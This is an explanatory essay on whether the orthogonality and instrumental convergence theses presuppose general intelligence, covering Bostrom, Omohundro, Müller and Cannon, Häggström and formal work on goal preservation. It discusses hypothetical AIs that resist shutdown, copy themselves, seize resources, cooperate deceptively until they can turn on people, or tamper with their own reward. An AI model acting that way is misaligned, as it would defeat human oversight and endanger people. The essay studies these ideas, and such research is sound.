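# Do the orthogonality and instrumental convergence arguments presuppose general intelligence?

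## What do the two theses say, and what did their authors mean by intelligence?

According to the orthogonality thesis, more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any goal, including goals that people would find pointless or monstrous. According to the instrumental convergence thesis, agents with very different goals will find many of the same means useful, above all staying in operation and gaining resources. The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out both theses in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), drawing in part on the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). Much of the case that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could end in catastrophe rests on these two theses.

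Both theses are about intelligent agents, but "intelligent" can mean different things. A good chess engine beats every human at chess and can do nothing else. It is a capable optimizer, meaning a system that reliably brings about outcomes ranking high on some objective, in whatever range of situations it handles. Few people would say it has anything like the breadth of a human mind. If the theses hold for any capable optimizer, they have some bearing on quite limited machines. If they need something close to a human mind, then anyone who doubts that such machines are coming has less reason to worry. The people who first made the arguments did not all mean the same thing by "intelligence".

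### The two theses

Bostrom states the orthogonality thesis this way: "Intelligence and final goals are orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary." On a graph with these axes, an agent's position on one doesn't determine its position on the other. Every point is a possible agent with some level of intelligence and some final goal. His deliberately odd examples include an AI that wants only to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay and another that wants to calculate the decimals of pi forever.

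This is a claim about which agents are possible, and Bostrom adds that it does not address how easy it would be to give a machine a particular goal. He also allows some exceptions. A very unintelligent system may lack the memory to hold a complicated goal, and a clever mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay clever for long. Armstrong went further in *General Purpose Intelligence* (2013), conceding that the thesis is false if taken literally, because some goals refer to the agent's own intelligence. He defends a restricted version, that highly intelligent agents can exist with almost any final goal, provided the goal is not too complex to be workable and does not refer to the agent's intelligence.

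A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it pursues because it helps with a final goal. Suppose a woman wants to spend Sunday with her sister, who lives two hours away by train. Seeing her sister is the final goal. Buying a ticket is instrumental, so if her sister visits her first, she no longer needs the ticket. The man sitting next to her on the train is going to a football match. His final goal is different, but he also had to get the money for a ticket, buy it, and stay alive on the way to the station.

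Instrumental convergence is that coincidence on a larger scale. Bostrom argues that some things improve an agent's chances of achieving its goal "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", and he infers that many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. He discusses five: survival, keeping the same final goals, better thinking, better technology and more resources. An agent with a goal about the future can usually do more to achieve it if it still exists, so it has a reason to preserve itself even if its designers didn't make it value its own survival. It also has a reason to keep its final goals, since a later self with different goals would work for those instead. Bostrom thinks keeping its goals may matter more than survival for software that can copy itself from one machine to another.

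He qualifies most of these five reasons and does not claim that all of them apply to every agent in every situation. An agent with access to good advice may have little use for more intelligence of its own. His illustration is the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a rock, attaches itself and digests part of its brain. An agent without efficient technology may find that acquiring extra resources uses up more than it gains, and one that faces rivals of similar strength may find the good resources already taken.

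If orthogonality holds, a very intelligent machine won't necessarily come to share human values just because it is intelligent, and if convergence holds, even a machine with a harmless-sounding goal won't necessarily leave people alone. For example, a machine whose only goal is to compute decimals of pi could compute more of them with more hardware, so it has a reason to acquire physical resources without limit and to remove threats to itself and its goal. Bostrom remarks in a footnote that humans might be threats and are certainly physical resources. Such a machine could behave well for years, as long as cooperating with people was the way to get the most decimals, and then turn on them without malice when it no longer was. But the machine would need to be able to turn its intelligence into a great deal of power, and neither thesis settles whether any machine will be able to do that. The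 philosopher Joseph Carlsmith later broke the whole case for concern into six steps, and the theses support only some of them.

### Four things "intelligence" can mean

*Economic Definition of Intelligence?* reports that the AI researcher Shane Legg once collected 71 definitions of intelligence: 18 from dictionaries, 35 from psychologists and 18 from people working on AI. But four ideas are enough to sort out the arguments here.

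Legg's own definition, developed with Marcus Hutter, is performance-based, meaning that it rates a system by how well it achieves goals, regardless of how it came to do so. In *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007), they wanted a single number to measure "an agent's general ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". In their model, the agent and the environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, and the agent responds with an action. The reward defines the goal, so an environment that rewards checkmate sets the goal of winning at chess.

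One of their examples is a guessing game. Someone tosses two coins, and the player guesses how many heads will come up and keeps the coins if the guess is right. With fair coins the best policy is to guess "one" every time. If the coins are heavily biased, a good agent will notice after a while and change its guess. Almost any test or puzzle fits this format, and the measure adds up an agent's results over all of them:

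$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} \, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

Here π is the agent, treated as a rule that chooses the next action based on everything that has happened so far. Each μ is an environment in E, the set of all environments that a computer program could describe and whose rewards never add up to more than 1. V is the agent's expected total reward in μ. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The factor 2 to the power of −K(μ) halves an environment's weight for every extra bit, so simple environments count far more than complicated ones. The sum, Υ, is the agent's universal intelligence.

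Legg and Hutter apply this measure to Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue's V is very high in the chess environment, but V cannot exceed 1, so even perfect chess can add no more to the total than the weight of that environment. If the shortest description of chess took, say, 1,000 bits, the weight would be 2 to the power of −1,000, a decimal with some three hundred zeros after the point. A trivial game with a ten-bit description could add up to about a thousandth, but Deep Blue would get almost nothing from it because it only plays chess. Its universal intelligence is therefore very low. Legg and Hutter rank it below a crude program that records which actions have led to reward after which observations, takes the best recorded action nine times in ten and otherwise acts at random.

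AIXI, a theoretical agent devised by Hutter, is at the other end of the scale. It gets the maximum score, but no computer could run it. Legg and Hutter do not know where humans would rank. They suggest that people might not score so well against some learning algorithms, because much of the human brain deals with input from the human senses.

Their choice of weights is open to dispute. They justify it by Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports linking intelligence to performance in many environments but rejects that justification for the weights. The weights matter because they determine the ranking. Deep Blue would rank as highly intelligent if they favoured board games heavily enough. Anyone who defines intelligence by performance has to choose which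 goals and situations count, and a verdict such as "very low" depends on that choice.

Bostrom uses "intelligence" in a narrower sense, to mean roughly "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". We can call this instrumental intelligence, the ability to find good means to a given goal. To show how little it includes, he borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who imagined a man who cares about his future pains and pleasures in the ordinary way, except that he never cares about any that will fall on a Tuesday. Bostrom takes no position on whether the man is irrational, because he could still have all the skills that Bostrom counts as intelligence.

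Whether Deep Blue counts as intelligent in this second sense depends on how one reads the words "in general". In chess, it foresees consequences and picks moves that lead to a win, which is means-ends reasoning of a high order. Bostrom allows that even a superintelligent agent might lack full instrumental rationality in some domains, but it would be a stretch to extend that allowance to a system that reasons in only one. Deep Blue probably has a great deal of instrumental intelligence about chess and none about anything else.

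The third meaning comes from the AI researcher François Chollet, who defines a system's intelligence in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) as its efficiency at acquiring skills over some range of tasks. One can think of this as a ratio. The numerator is the skill the system reaches, with more credit where the task takes it further from what it has already met. The denominator is the prior knowledge it started with and the experience it used. If two systems begin with the same knowledge and get the same amount of practice, the one that ends up more skilled is the more intelligent.

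Chollet separates skill from intelligence because, with unlimited prior knowledge or practice, engineers can make a system highly skilled at any number of tasks even if it can hardly generalise. He regards skill as "merely the output of the process of intelligence". One speaker in *On a measure of intelligence*, a 2024 dialogue, agrees with Chollet that efficient learning is a manifestation of intelligence but doubts that the everyday notion comes down to it.

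Deep Blue does badly here too, for a different reason. Its programmers supplied its chess ability in advance, so the ratio's denominator is large. Legg and Hutter observe that if someone changed the rules of chess, Kasparov would still be a formidable player, whereas Deep Blue would be useless until people had reworked it. An engine that taught itself through millions of games against copies of itself would have needed a lot of experience instead, so it still wouldn't be very intelligent by Chollet's standard, however well it played.

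Performance and learning efficiency are closer than the labels suggest, however. One of Legg and Hutter's test environments rewards the agent whenever its action differs from its previous one, and the available reward halves with every turn. An agent that misses the first three rewards while it works out the pattern has lost seven eighths of the total. Slow learning therefore also lowers the score under their definition, at least in environments like this one. But Legg and Hutter would give full marks to an agent that starts out knowing the right answer, while Chollet would mark it down for relying on prior knowledge.

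The remaining meaning is humanlike breadth, the ability to do more or less whatever people can do, including asking whether one's goals are worth having. It has no formula and is the closest to ordinary speech. Armstrong defines a human-level AI as one that does any task at least as well as an average person, and his examples include composing ironic limericks, shopping for Halloween costumes and debating the place of religion in politics. People have the reflective ability in mind when they object that a truly intelligent being would see that counting sand is a silly way to spend eternity. Deep Blue has neither the breadth nor the reflective ability, since it cannot write a limerick or consider whether to play chess.

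Bostrom answers the objection by keeping this kind of reflection out of his definition of intelligence. Even if there are moral facts, and anyone who fully understood them would want to act on them, a machine might be excellent at planning and still lack the faculty needed to understand them. This definition protects the orthogonality thesis, but it also leaves the case for catastrophe open to criticism from Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon, among others, who charge that the case shifts between two meanings of "intelligence". It uses the instrumental meaning for the orthogonality thesis, and the general, broadly humanlike meaning for the separate claim that AI may become superintelligent.

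### What the original arguments assume

Omohundro's version came first and sounds the most sweeping. He claims that certain drives will appear in "sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design", where a drive is a tendency that a system will have unless somebody takes specific steps against it. He presented the argument at a conference in March 2008. In the transcript, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro 2009), he says even more plainly that the argument applies whatever the system's goal is, and whether the system consists of neural networks, theorem provers or genetic algorithms. He defines an intelligent system as one that tries to accomplish some goal by taking the actions most likely to accomplish it. That definition includes neither breadth of tasks nor fast learning.

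His leading example is a chess robot, which he chose because it sounds harmless. He argues that unless its makers design it very carefully, it will resist being unplugged, copy itself onto other machines and steal resources. His argument starts from self-improvement. A system that improves its own algorithms will do better at its goal from then on, so it has a strong reason to try. But a careless change could also alter the goal, which would be a disaster by the standard of the present goal. The system therefore has reason to work out exactly what its goals are and to guard them.

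Omohundro expects a self-improving system to look for flaws in itself, such as circular preferences, and remove them where this takes a reasonable amount of resources. For example, someone who prefers being in Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles and waste fuel. A system that removed all such flaws would act like the rational agent of economic theory, which maximises a utility function, a numerical score for how desirable each outcome is. Such an agent will protect its utility function in all but a few unusual cases. It will also protect itself, since a chess robot cannot play without power, and it will want space, time, energy and matter because these help with almost any goal.

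Omohundro's chess robot needs many abilities besides playing chess. He states one condition openly, that the system has "at least some ability to model the future effects of its actions". His example implies the others. The robot has to represent itself as a physical thing that someone can switch off, whereas Deep Blue represented only the game of chess. The robot also has to understand its own code well enough to improve it. If its designers put up barriers, it has to treat them as problems to solve, perhaps by building a second agent to do what it cannot do itself. In another version, on his site Self-Aware Systems, the robot seeks access to other people's computers only once it "learns about the internet" and realises that programs running there could improve its play.

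So the robot in the argument has a narrow goal but fairly broad knowledge, which the label "chess robot" makes easy to miss. Omohundro assumes generality, in the sense of a world model that extends well beyond the game, although his definition of an intelligent system doesn't include it. He doesn't assume humanlike reflection, since the robot has to find out what its goals are but never has to ask whether they are good.

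Some readers have taken him to be describing present-day machines. *The fantasies around “basic AI drives”* (2018), a critical blog post from Responsible Intelligent Systems, presents the argument as one about AIs "of the kind we already have". He invited that reading by telling his audience that the argument covered every system they had discussed at the conference. But he also said "sufficiently powerful", and Benson-Tilsen and Soares keep a similar qualifier when they restate his claim in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*. They find the arguments intuitively compelling but "primarily philosophical", which seems right. Much depends on the word "sufficiently", and Omohundro never says in the talk how much power is sufficient.

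In October 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent defender of the case for AI risk, defined intelligence as efficient cross-domain optimization, which makes generality part of the word's meaning. *[SEQ RERUN] Efficient Cross-Domain Optimization* summarizes intelligence as optimization power divided by the resources a system needs, or by the amount of optimization that went into making it. The "cross-domain" requirement excludes Deep Blue, which could only play chess. The definition shows what Yudkowsky took an intelligent machine to be, but it isn't an argument for either thesis, so it cannot show that the theses need generality.

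By including the word "efficient", Yudkowsky was already dividing achievement by resources eleven years before Chollet, so Chollet's definition is closer to earlier writing about AI risk than it can seem. One of Yudkowsky's two denominators, the optimization that went into making the system, resembles Chollet's prior knowledge. But Yudkowsky divides by resources in general, while Chollet divides skill by knowledge and experience in particular, and a machine could use little computing time and still need a lot of practice. *What is Intelligence?* (Muehlhauser, 2013) later offers "optimization power divided by resources used" as a working definition, with optimization power meaning the ability to achieve goals across a range of environments. That is close to Legg and Hutter's idea, divided by resources. Whether dividing by resources makes any difference to the danger is a separate question.

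Bostrom treats the two theses differently. He applies orthogonality to "more or less any level of intelligence", including very low levels. His central reason is that a search for good plans can serve any goal, and that reason applies even to a system competent in only one domain. For example, a program that plans only chess moves could search for the quickest way to lose, which would be a small instance of the thesis.

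Instrumental convergence comes with a condition: the agents must have "a sufficient level of intelligence". The thesis has two parts, and the condition belongs to the second. That certain means would help with many goals is a fact about goals and situations, and it holds whether or not the agent has noticed. That agents will pursue those means is a prediction, and it depends on their noticing. Bostrom says that an agent is more likely to recognise such reasons the more intelligent it is, and so he concentrates on a hypothetical superintelligence that reasons about means far better than any human. Several of his examples make sense only for a machine like that. In one, an agent fills the reachable universe with self-copying spacecraft. In another, an agent whose whole ambition is to make 32 paperclips goes on acquiring resources after it has finished, so that it can keep checking that there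 really are 32. (He adds that this would happen only if checking cost it nothing that it cared about.)

Bostrom's argument for orthogonality therefore does not use generality. His treatment of convergence uses it partly as an illustration, since he chose superintelligence as the clearest case, and partly as a premise, since he expects the prediction to become more reliable as the agent gets better at reasoning. He does not say where between a chess program and a superintelligence the prediction starts to hold.

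Armstrong includes generality in his definitions but seems to make little use of it. He defines an AI as an algorithm that can achieve goals "in varied and general situations". He would have preferred the word "efficiency" to "intelligence", meaning the ability to solve problems effectively with limited knowledge and resources. His definition is still based on performance, although the talk of efficiency resembles Chollet's, because he says explicitly that what matters is whether the agent achieves its goals, not whether its inner workings fit somebody's definition.

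Armstrong's arguments rely on the fact that the same machinery can serve different ends. AIXI, for example, maximises whatever reward signal it is given. Another example is an Oracle, a superintelligent system that does nothing except answer questions accurately. A human-level AI with some goal G could ask the Oracle what each available action would lead to, then pick the one that best serves G. Together they would form a superintelligent agent with goal G. Armstrong argues that anyone who rejects orthogonality must claim both that no such Oracle can exist and that a human society with a million years, vast resources and every incentive would still fail to build an efficient algorithm that pursues G. Both claims are hard to accept. The Oracle needs wide knowledge if the combined agent is to pursue G well in the real world, but swapping one goal for another doesn't require that knowledge and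 would work equally well with an Oracle that could answer questions only about chess.

Armstrong uses narrow machines to make his point intuitive. He notes that nobody expects the trigger of a cruise missile to hold back because people will die. He also repeats an online commentator's question about how good a chess computer would have to get at chess before it began to feed the hungry. It never would, because a better chess computer is only better at chess. A sceptic about instrumental convergence can likewise ask Omohundro how good at chess the machine would have to get before it began to guard its plug. If skill at chess never leads to charity, it is hard to see why it should lead to self-defence, unless the machine has somehow come to represent the fact that it has a plug.

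## Do the two theses need different kinds of intelligence?

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, use this puzzle about chess and plugs to object to the whole argument that AI could cause a catastrophe. They argue that a machine clever enough to escape human control would also be clever enough to question its goals.

### One word, two meanings

They reconstruct the case as two premises and a conclusion:

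1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and people would not be able to control it.
2. Intelligence at any level can go with any goal.
3. So superintelligent AI is an existential risk, meaning that it could lead to the extinction of humanity.

Müller and Cannon accept both premises, provided that "intelligence" can mean something different in each. The premise about control needs general intelligence that is as broad as a human's and then exceeds it. Its defenders imagine a machine that first matches people, then designs better machines, and ends up far ahead of people in nearly every field. Since people can reflect on their own goals, Müller and Cannon count that ability as part of general intelligence. The orthogonality premise needs only instrumental intelligence. In the usual models of a rational agent, including AIXI, somebody supplies the goal, and it stays the same however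 good the agent gets at pursuing it.

An argument is invalid if a word changes meaning between its premises, even if every premise is true. One might answer that a generally intelligent machine also has instrumental intelligence, so orthogonality still applies to it. Müller and Cannon reply that orthogonality would then hold only for the instrumental part of the machine's mind, and that the rest might still change its goals.

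The argument works only if a single meaning of "intelligence" makes both premises true. Müller and Cannon try general intelligence in both premises, then instrumental intelligence in both, and they think both attempts fail.

### A program that plays to lose

Nobody in this dispute denies orthogonality for instrumental intelligence, and a very small program is enough to show why it holds. Suppose five matches lie on a table. Two players take turns to remove one or two of them, and whoever takes the last match wins. A program that moves first can follow every possible game to its end, since there are only eight. It scores a game +1 if it took the last match itself and −1 if its opponent did. Then it works backwards from the endings, on the assumption that it will always choose the move with the highest score and its opponent the move with the lowest:

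$$V(s) = \begin{cases} f(s) & \text{if the game is over} \\ \max_{m} V(s_m) & \text{if it is the program's turn} \\ \min_{m} V(s_m) & \text{if it is the opponent's turn} \end{cases}$$

Here s is a position, s with the subscript m is the position after move m, and f is the evaluation, which is +1 or −1 at the end of the game. The search picks the move that takes two matches, leaving three. Whatever the opponent does next, the program can take the last match.

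Now put a minus sign in front of f and change nothing else. The program goes through the same eight games by the same rule, and this time it takes one match, which leaves four. If the opponent takes one, the program takes two. If the opponent takes two, the program takes one. Either way a single match remains and the opponent has to take it. The program has forced its own defeat as skilfully as it would have forced a win. (The minus sign also makes it assume that its opponent is trying to lose. An opponent who wants to win only makes the job easier.)

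The same competence can serve opposite goals, and a faster computer with a bigger game would be better at achieving either one. The example requires no breadth, learning or reflection. It shows that skill at searching for good moves doesn't determine the goal of the search.

The example is simpler than most real programs, though. Chess programs can't search to the end of the game from most positions, so they stop early and estimate who is ahead, for instance by counting pieces. That estimate contains knowledge about how to win. With a minus sign in front of it, the program would give its pieces away, but it takes strong pieces to force an unwilling opponent to checkmate you. So the minus sign reverses the goal but also removes some of the program's competence, and the programmers would have to write a new estimate. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell doubts more generally that anyone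 can separate a system's goals from its intelligence. If a system has learned its goals and its knowledge together, there may be no line of code to put the minus sign in front of. That would make it hard to change an existing system's goal, but orthogonality requires only that a chess program with a good estimate for losing is also possible.

The example does not show how a broader system would behave. The match program represents only matches and turns, so it cannot evaluate whether losing is worth the effort. A system with a broad enough world model could represent its own evaluation as a fact about the world and reason about it.

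### Would a broader mind give up a bad goal?

Müller and Cannon expect that a generally intelligent agent might revise its goals. People reflect on their goals, often because two of them conflict and sometimes on ethical grounds, and then revise them. Someone brought up to count grains of sand could think about it and stop. An intellect that far exceeds ours in nearly every domain should be able to do the same. A defender of orthogonality would have to say that intelligent agents cannot reflect on their goals, that they can but would not, that they would never revise a goal as a result, or that they would revise it but not act on the new one. Müller and Cannon think all of these conflict with the fact that people sometimes reflect, revise and act accordingly.

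The mathematician Olle Häggström goes through these four possibilities in a reply, *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (Häggström, 2021). He agrees that a superintelligent machine could reflect on its goals, because by definition it can do whatever people can do, and that it would act on its revised goals, because an AI's goal is whatever its actions aim at. He says it would think about instrumental goals all the time, since choosing them well is much of what intelligence is for, but he is unsure how often it would reflect on its final goal. People seem to benefit from reflecting on their lives, and they do it more than other animals, but he admits that extending this trend to machines would be "extrapolating wildly". He suspects that the answer depends on the machine's design.

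The remaining possibility, and Häggström's main answer, is that it would reflect and keep its goal anyway. He imagines a machine that wants to maximise paperclip production and starts to wonder whether it should preserve ecosystems instead. It needs a criterion to compare the two goals, and because it hasn't changed its goal yet, the criterion is still how many paperclips each would lead to. By that criterion, it should nearly always keep its current goal.

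The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such an intelligent paperclip-making machine could not see that ecosystems matter more than paperclips. Häggström answered that a machine that gave up paperclips for this reason would never have had them as its final goal. Its goal would have been to make paperclips until it found something worthier.

He does allow for exceptions. Suppose a stronger AI captures the paperclip maximiser, reads its source code and demands that it adopt ecosystem preservation as its goal. If the maximiser refuses, the stronger AI will destroy it and every paperclip it comes across. If the maximiser agrees, the stronger AI will build and maintain a mountain of 10 to the power of 17 paperclips. The maximiser works out that agreeing leads to more paperclips, so it changes its final goal in order to serve the old one.

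Häggström also thinks people are more flexible because they have little insight into what they ultimately want, if they have final goals at all, so they try things out until something suits them. On this view, someone who gives up counting sand has found out what she wanted all along. He compares the single-minded machine to a heroin addict who can think of alternatives but still robs his mother to pay for the next dose.

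This explanation is speculative, and it might apply to some machines as well as to people. A system that acquired its goals through training might be as unclear about them as we are. But Müller and Cannon need more than the fact that people sometimes revise their goals. The argument's conclusion is that there is a risk, and there is one if some uncontrollable machine could have a goal that is bad for people and keep it long enough to act on it. The orthogonality thesis is a much stronger claim. To remove the risk, broad intelligence would have to lead to revision fairly reliably, and the new goals would have to be harmless to people.

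### Getting off the board

Müller and Cannon's other attempt to save the argument uses instrumental intelligence in both premises, and their objection to this version is stronger. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo is already superhuman at finding good means to its goal, winning at the board game Go, and it threatens nobody. They say a chess program has no information about the rest of the world, including its own workings and what chess pieces look like, so it is hard to see how it could consider anything else.

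Müller and Cannon describe this limit as a frame, the set of facts and options that a system treats as relevant to its problem. The word refers to the frame problem, the classic AI difficulty of specifying what is relevant in a given situation. Omohundro's chess robot becomes dangerous only when its frame widens from chess moves to include its power supply. Müller and Cannon regard the ability to move between narrow and wide frames as a feature of general intelligence. A general has to keep working out what the problem is, and may decide to lose a battle to win the war, while a foot soldier looks for good ways to carry out his orders.

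So they offer defenders of the case a choice. If the machine stays inside its frame, it is no great threat. If it can step outside and notice that it can't win when someone has switched it off, why would it stop short of noticing that winning may not matter? To show how arbitrary the stopping point looks, they imagine AlphaGo+++, a vastly improved Go program, and list fourteen thoughts it might have. The case for catastrophe needs four of them to be accessible to it:

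- It could rob a bank and bribe its opponent.
- It can't win if someone turns it off.
- Dominating the world would improve its chances.
- So would killing everyone.

The other ten are supposed to be inaccessible. They include the thoughts that winning by better play is more honourable than by bribery, that one should avoid stabbing people because it hurts them, that world domination may involve suffering and violations of rights, that consistent goals are better than inconsistent ones, and that some things are more important than winning at Go.

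Häggström replies that "accessible" is ambiguous. A proposition is weakly accessible to a machine if the machine can consider whether it is true, and strongly accessible if the machine can also conclude that it is true. All fourteen thoughts are weakly accessible to a superintelligence, because people can consider them. They need not all be strongly accessible, because a more intelligent agent is less likely to reach false conclusions, such as that the moon is made of green cheese. One of Müller and Cannon's ten thoughts is that killing all humans has negative utility, other things being equal. If "utility" means the number of Go games the machine wins, this is false, because killing everyone has a utility of exactly zero when the number of wins is held equal. A machine that rejects the proposition for this reason has made no mistake.

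The ten thoughts are of different kinds. That world domination may cause suffering is mostly a prediction, and a machine planning to dominate the world would need to know how people are likely to react. That stabbing people hurts them is a fact, although the thought goes on to draw a moral conclusion from it. Omohundro's self-improving system would conclude that consistent goals are better, since circular preferences waste resources. The remaining thoughts concern what is worth caring about, such as the importance of honour or the unimportance of Go. A wide frame would give a machine all the facts on the list, but whether those facts would change its goals is a separate question. So there is a principled place to draw the line, between thoughts about what is worth caring about and the rest, though Müller and Cannon don't draw it there.

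Müller and Cannon's own examples also suggest that stepping outside a frame to find better means is different from reflecting on one's ends. A general who gives up a battle to win the war has revised an instrumental goal and kept the final one. She has a much wider frame than the foot soldier, but she never asks whether the war is worth winning. Similarly, an adult who lets a child win at chess does so because the game was a means to an enjoyable afternoon for both of them. People can also question their final goals, but that is a separate ability, and Müller and Cannon move from one to the other rather quickly. Near the end of this discussion, they concede that there may be a continuum from strictly instrumental intelligence, through some widening of frames, to unlimited consideration of goals, and that a technical "middle way" may exist. The machine that worries people like Bostrom would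 be somewhere in the middle, with wide knowledge and a fixed final goal.

Häggström assumes that AlphaGo+++ is superintelligent, which lets him assume that it can think about bribes and power supplies, but he doesn't explain how a machine would gain that ability. Müller and Cannon's question about how a narrow optimizer comes to have a wider frame is therefore still a good one. It applies to the instrumental convergence thesis rather than to orthogonality, since orthogonality holds for the match program, which never considers anything outside its game.

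Müller and Cannon accept that highly capable instrumental AI could do significant damage if people design or use it badly, and that this may amount to a catastrophic risk, a category that includes very large and lasting harm short of extinction. They deny only that this danger comes from a superintelligence or a singularity, and they acknowledge that they may have made a mistake.

### When does an agent keep its goal?

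Häggström's main answer assumes that a machine will judge any change of goal by the goal it has now. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) work out mathematically when judging changes this way leads an agent to keep its goal. In their model, an agent can rewrite its policy (the rule by which it chooses actions) or its utility function whenever it acts. They compare three ways for such an agent to assess its options.

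| Agent | Goal it uses to score the future | Does it take into account how it will act after the change? | What it does with the chance to rewrite its goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The goal it will have by then | Makes no difference | Rewrites it so that any outcome counts as perfect |
| Ignorant | Its present goal | No | May rewrite it by accident |
| Realistic | Its present goal | Yes | Makes only harmless changes |

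In slightly simplified notation, the realistic agent gives an action a the value

$$Q(h,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,u_{\text{now}}(h') + \gamma\, V_{\text{now}}(h', \pi_{\text{next}})\,\right]$$

where h is everything that has happened so far and h′ is the same history with the action and its immediate result added. The present goal gives h′ the score u. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later results count for less. V is the value of everything that follows, again by the present goal, if the agent then acts on π, the policy it will have after any rewriting. The subscripts do the work here. The agent foresees that it will act differently, but it goes on scoring the results by what it wants now.

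Everitt and colleagues illustrate the difference with a generally intelligent agent, meaning one with wide abilities, that plays chess by typing moves into a text interface. The agent discovers a bug that would let it replace its utility function with one that always returns 1, the highest possible score. A hedonistic agent uses the bug because it then expects the highest possible total, which is 10 if γ is 0.9. A realistic agent does not use the bug, because it foresees that its future self would stop caring about chess and lose games, which is bad by its present goal.

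Everitt and colleagues prove that an optimal realistic agent never changes itself into something that would do worse by its original goal. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) had already reached a similar result, and noted that it agrees with Jürgen Schmidhuber's conclusion about the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites its own code. The machine changes its goal only if it can first prove that the change is useful by its current goal. The proof by Everitt and colleagues assumes that the agent already knows how each action would modify it. They also point out that a realistic agent might still tamper with the program that reports the results of its games.

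So Häggström's mechanism works for agents of a certain design, and intelligence alone doesn't guarantee that design. This helps Müller and Cannon a little, because a machine with broad abilities could well abandon its final goal. But a change of goal is only reassuring if there is some reason to expect a change for the better, and the hedonistic chess player abandons its goal without any moral insight. In the worst case that Everitt and colleagues describe, it ends up caring only about surviving to enjoy its perfect score, and might be hard to stop. In a milder case, it doesn't mind if someone shuts it down.

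Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, go further and deny that rationality requires an agent to keep its goals. They distinguish means-rationality, which is adopting suitable means to one's ends, from ends-rationality, which is choosing one's ends for good reasons. The instrumental convergence thesis relies only on means-rationality. They argue that dropping a goal doesn't violate means-rationality, because by the time the agent fails to achieve the goal, it no longer has it.

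One of their examples is Marian, who wants to paint a wall blue. The job takes two days, and unless she presses a "goal preserve" button on the first day, she will lose interest and never finish. She paints on the first day, as her goal requires, but doesn't press the button. She doesn't paint on the second day, but she no longer wants a blue wall, so she isn't being irrational then either.

A critic in the online discussion of *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that Marian makes her mistake on the first day, when she decides not to press the button even though she wants the wall blue and knows that it will stay unpainted unless she presses. The paper anticipates this objection and replies that means-rationality does not forbid people to set themselves up to fail at a goal they will no longer have. That seems unconvincing, since Marian is choosing against what she wants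 when she chooses. In the discussion, Southan claims less than the paper's title may suggest. He agrees that keeping a goal usually makes an agent more likely to achieve it, and he isn't predicting what any machine will do. He also finds it plausible that future AIs will score the future by their present goals, but he argues that this is an extra assumption about how people build AIs, while the convergence thesis was meant to cover every rational agent, however alien. Read this way, the timing problem supports the earlier finding by Everitt and colleagues that goal preservation depends on how the agent scores the future. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) cites the timing paper among the replies to the argument from instrumental convergence.

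Greater knowledge might also change a goal more directly. Totschnig (2020), in *Fully Autonomous AI*, argues that a general AI could modify its final goal as its understanding of the world develops. *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making* explains, in a commentary on him, that the usual argument against this concerns an agent fixated on maximising one function and able to predict which actions would alter it. But a goal may depend on a picture of the world that turns out to be wrong. If a machine is told to keep a river as it has always been, and then learns that the river has changed course every few centuries, it has to decide what its goal meant, and the original goal may not settle that. This kind of change comes from breadth of knowledge, and a match-playing program would never face it. Still, there is no particular reason to expect the new interpretation to be better for people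 than the old one.

### What moral realism would change

Häggström admits that most of his argument would fail if three views were all true: there are objective moral truths (moral realism), any sufficiently intelligent agent can find out what they are (which he calls moral cognitivism), and any such agent that knows them will act on them (moral internalism). He calls this combination the Moral Realism Tall Order. If all three views are true, the paperclip maximiser will see that its goal is wrong and give it up. He also concedes that his answer to Lindenfors was partly circular. He had said that a machine that drops paperclips for something worthier never had paperclips as its final goal. That assumes a mind can hold such a goal stably, which is the point in dispute.

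The package needs all three parts. A machine might work out that killing everyone breaks the Ten Commandments, or that it lowers the world's total of pleasure minus suffering, and be unmoved because it cares about Go instead. Even if it accepted that killing is objectively wrong, that knowledge would stop it only if it were the kind of agent that such knowledge motivates. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Instrumental Rationality* makes a related distinction between what an agent has reason to do and what it would be coherent for it to do. On desire-based theories, even a madman ought to intend the means to his mad end, while on value-based theories he presumably ought not to. If value-based theories are right, we can say that the paperclip maximiser is ignoring good reasons, but it could coherently go on ignoring them and still make a great many paperclips.

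Müller and Cannon consider two ideas that defenders of the case might use. One is relativism, the view that any goal is as good as any other, so a machine has nothing to discover by reflection. They object that nobody who makes the argument states or defends this assumption. The other is that a machine might have moral insight but lack the motivation to act on it. They say this would need its own defence, and anyone who had one would no longer need orthogonality. Their second objection is odd, because Bostrom's version of orthogonality already allows for agents that know what is right and do something else. The thesis concerns what an agent pursues and doesn't limit what it may believe about ethics. Häggström suspects that Müller and Cannon are moral realists without saying so. He also rejects their suggestion that people who doubt moral realism cannot discuss which outcomes are better, since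 he doubts moral realism himself and discusses ethics almost daily.

Even the full package would not guarantee human survival, because survival depends on what the objective morality requires. Bostrom considers the possibility that it requires maximizing pleasure. A superintelligence that acted on this would have strong moral reasons to turn all the matter it could reach into whatever produces pleasure most efficiently, which is unlikely to be human brains. He suggests a compromise in which people would keep the Milky Way. Müller and Cannon think that some arguments favour human extinction as the ethically best outcome, though they don't endorse it.

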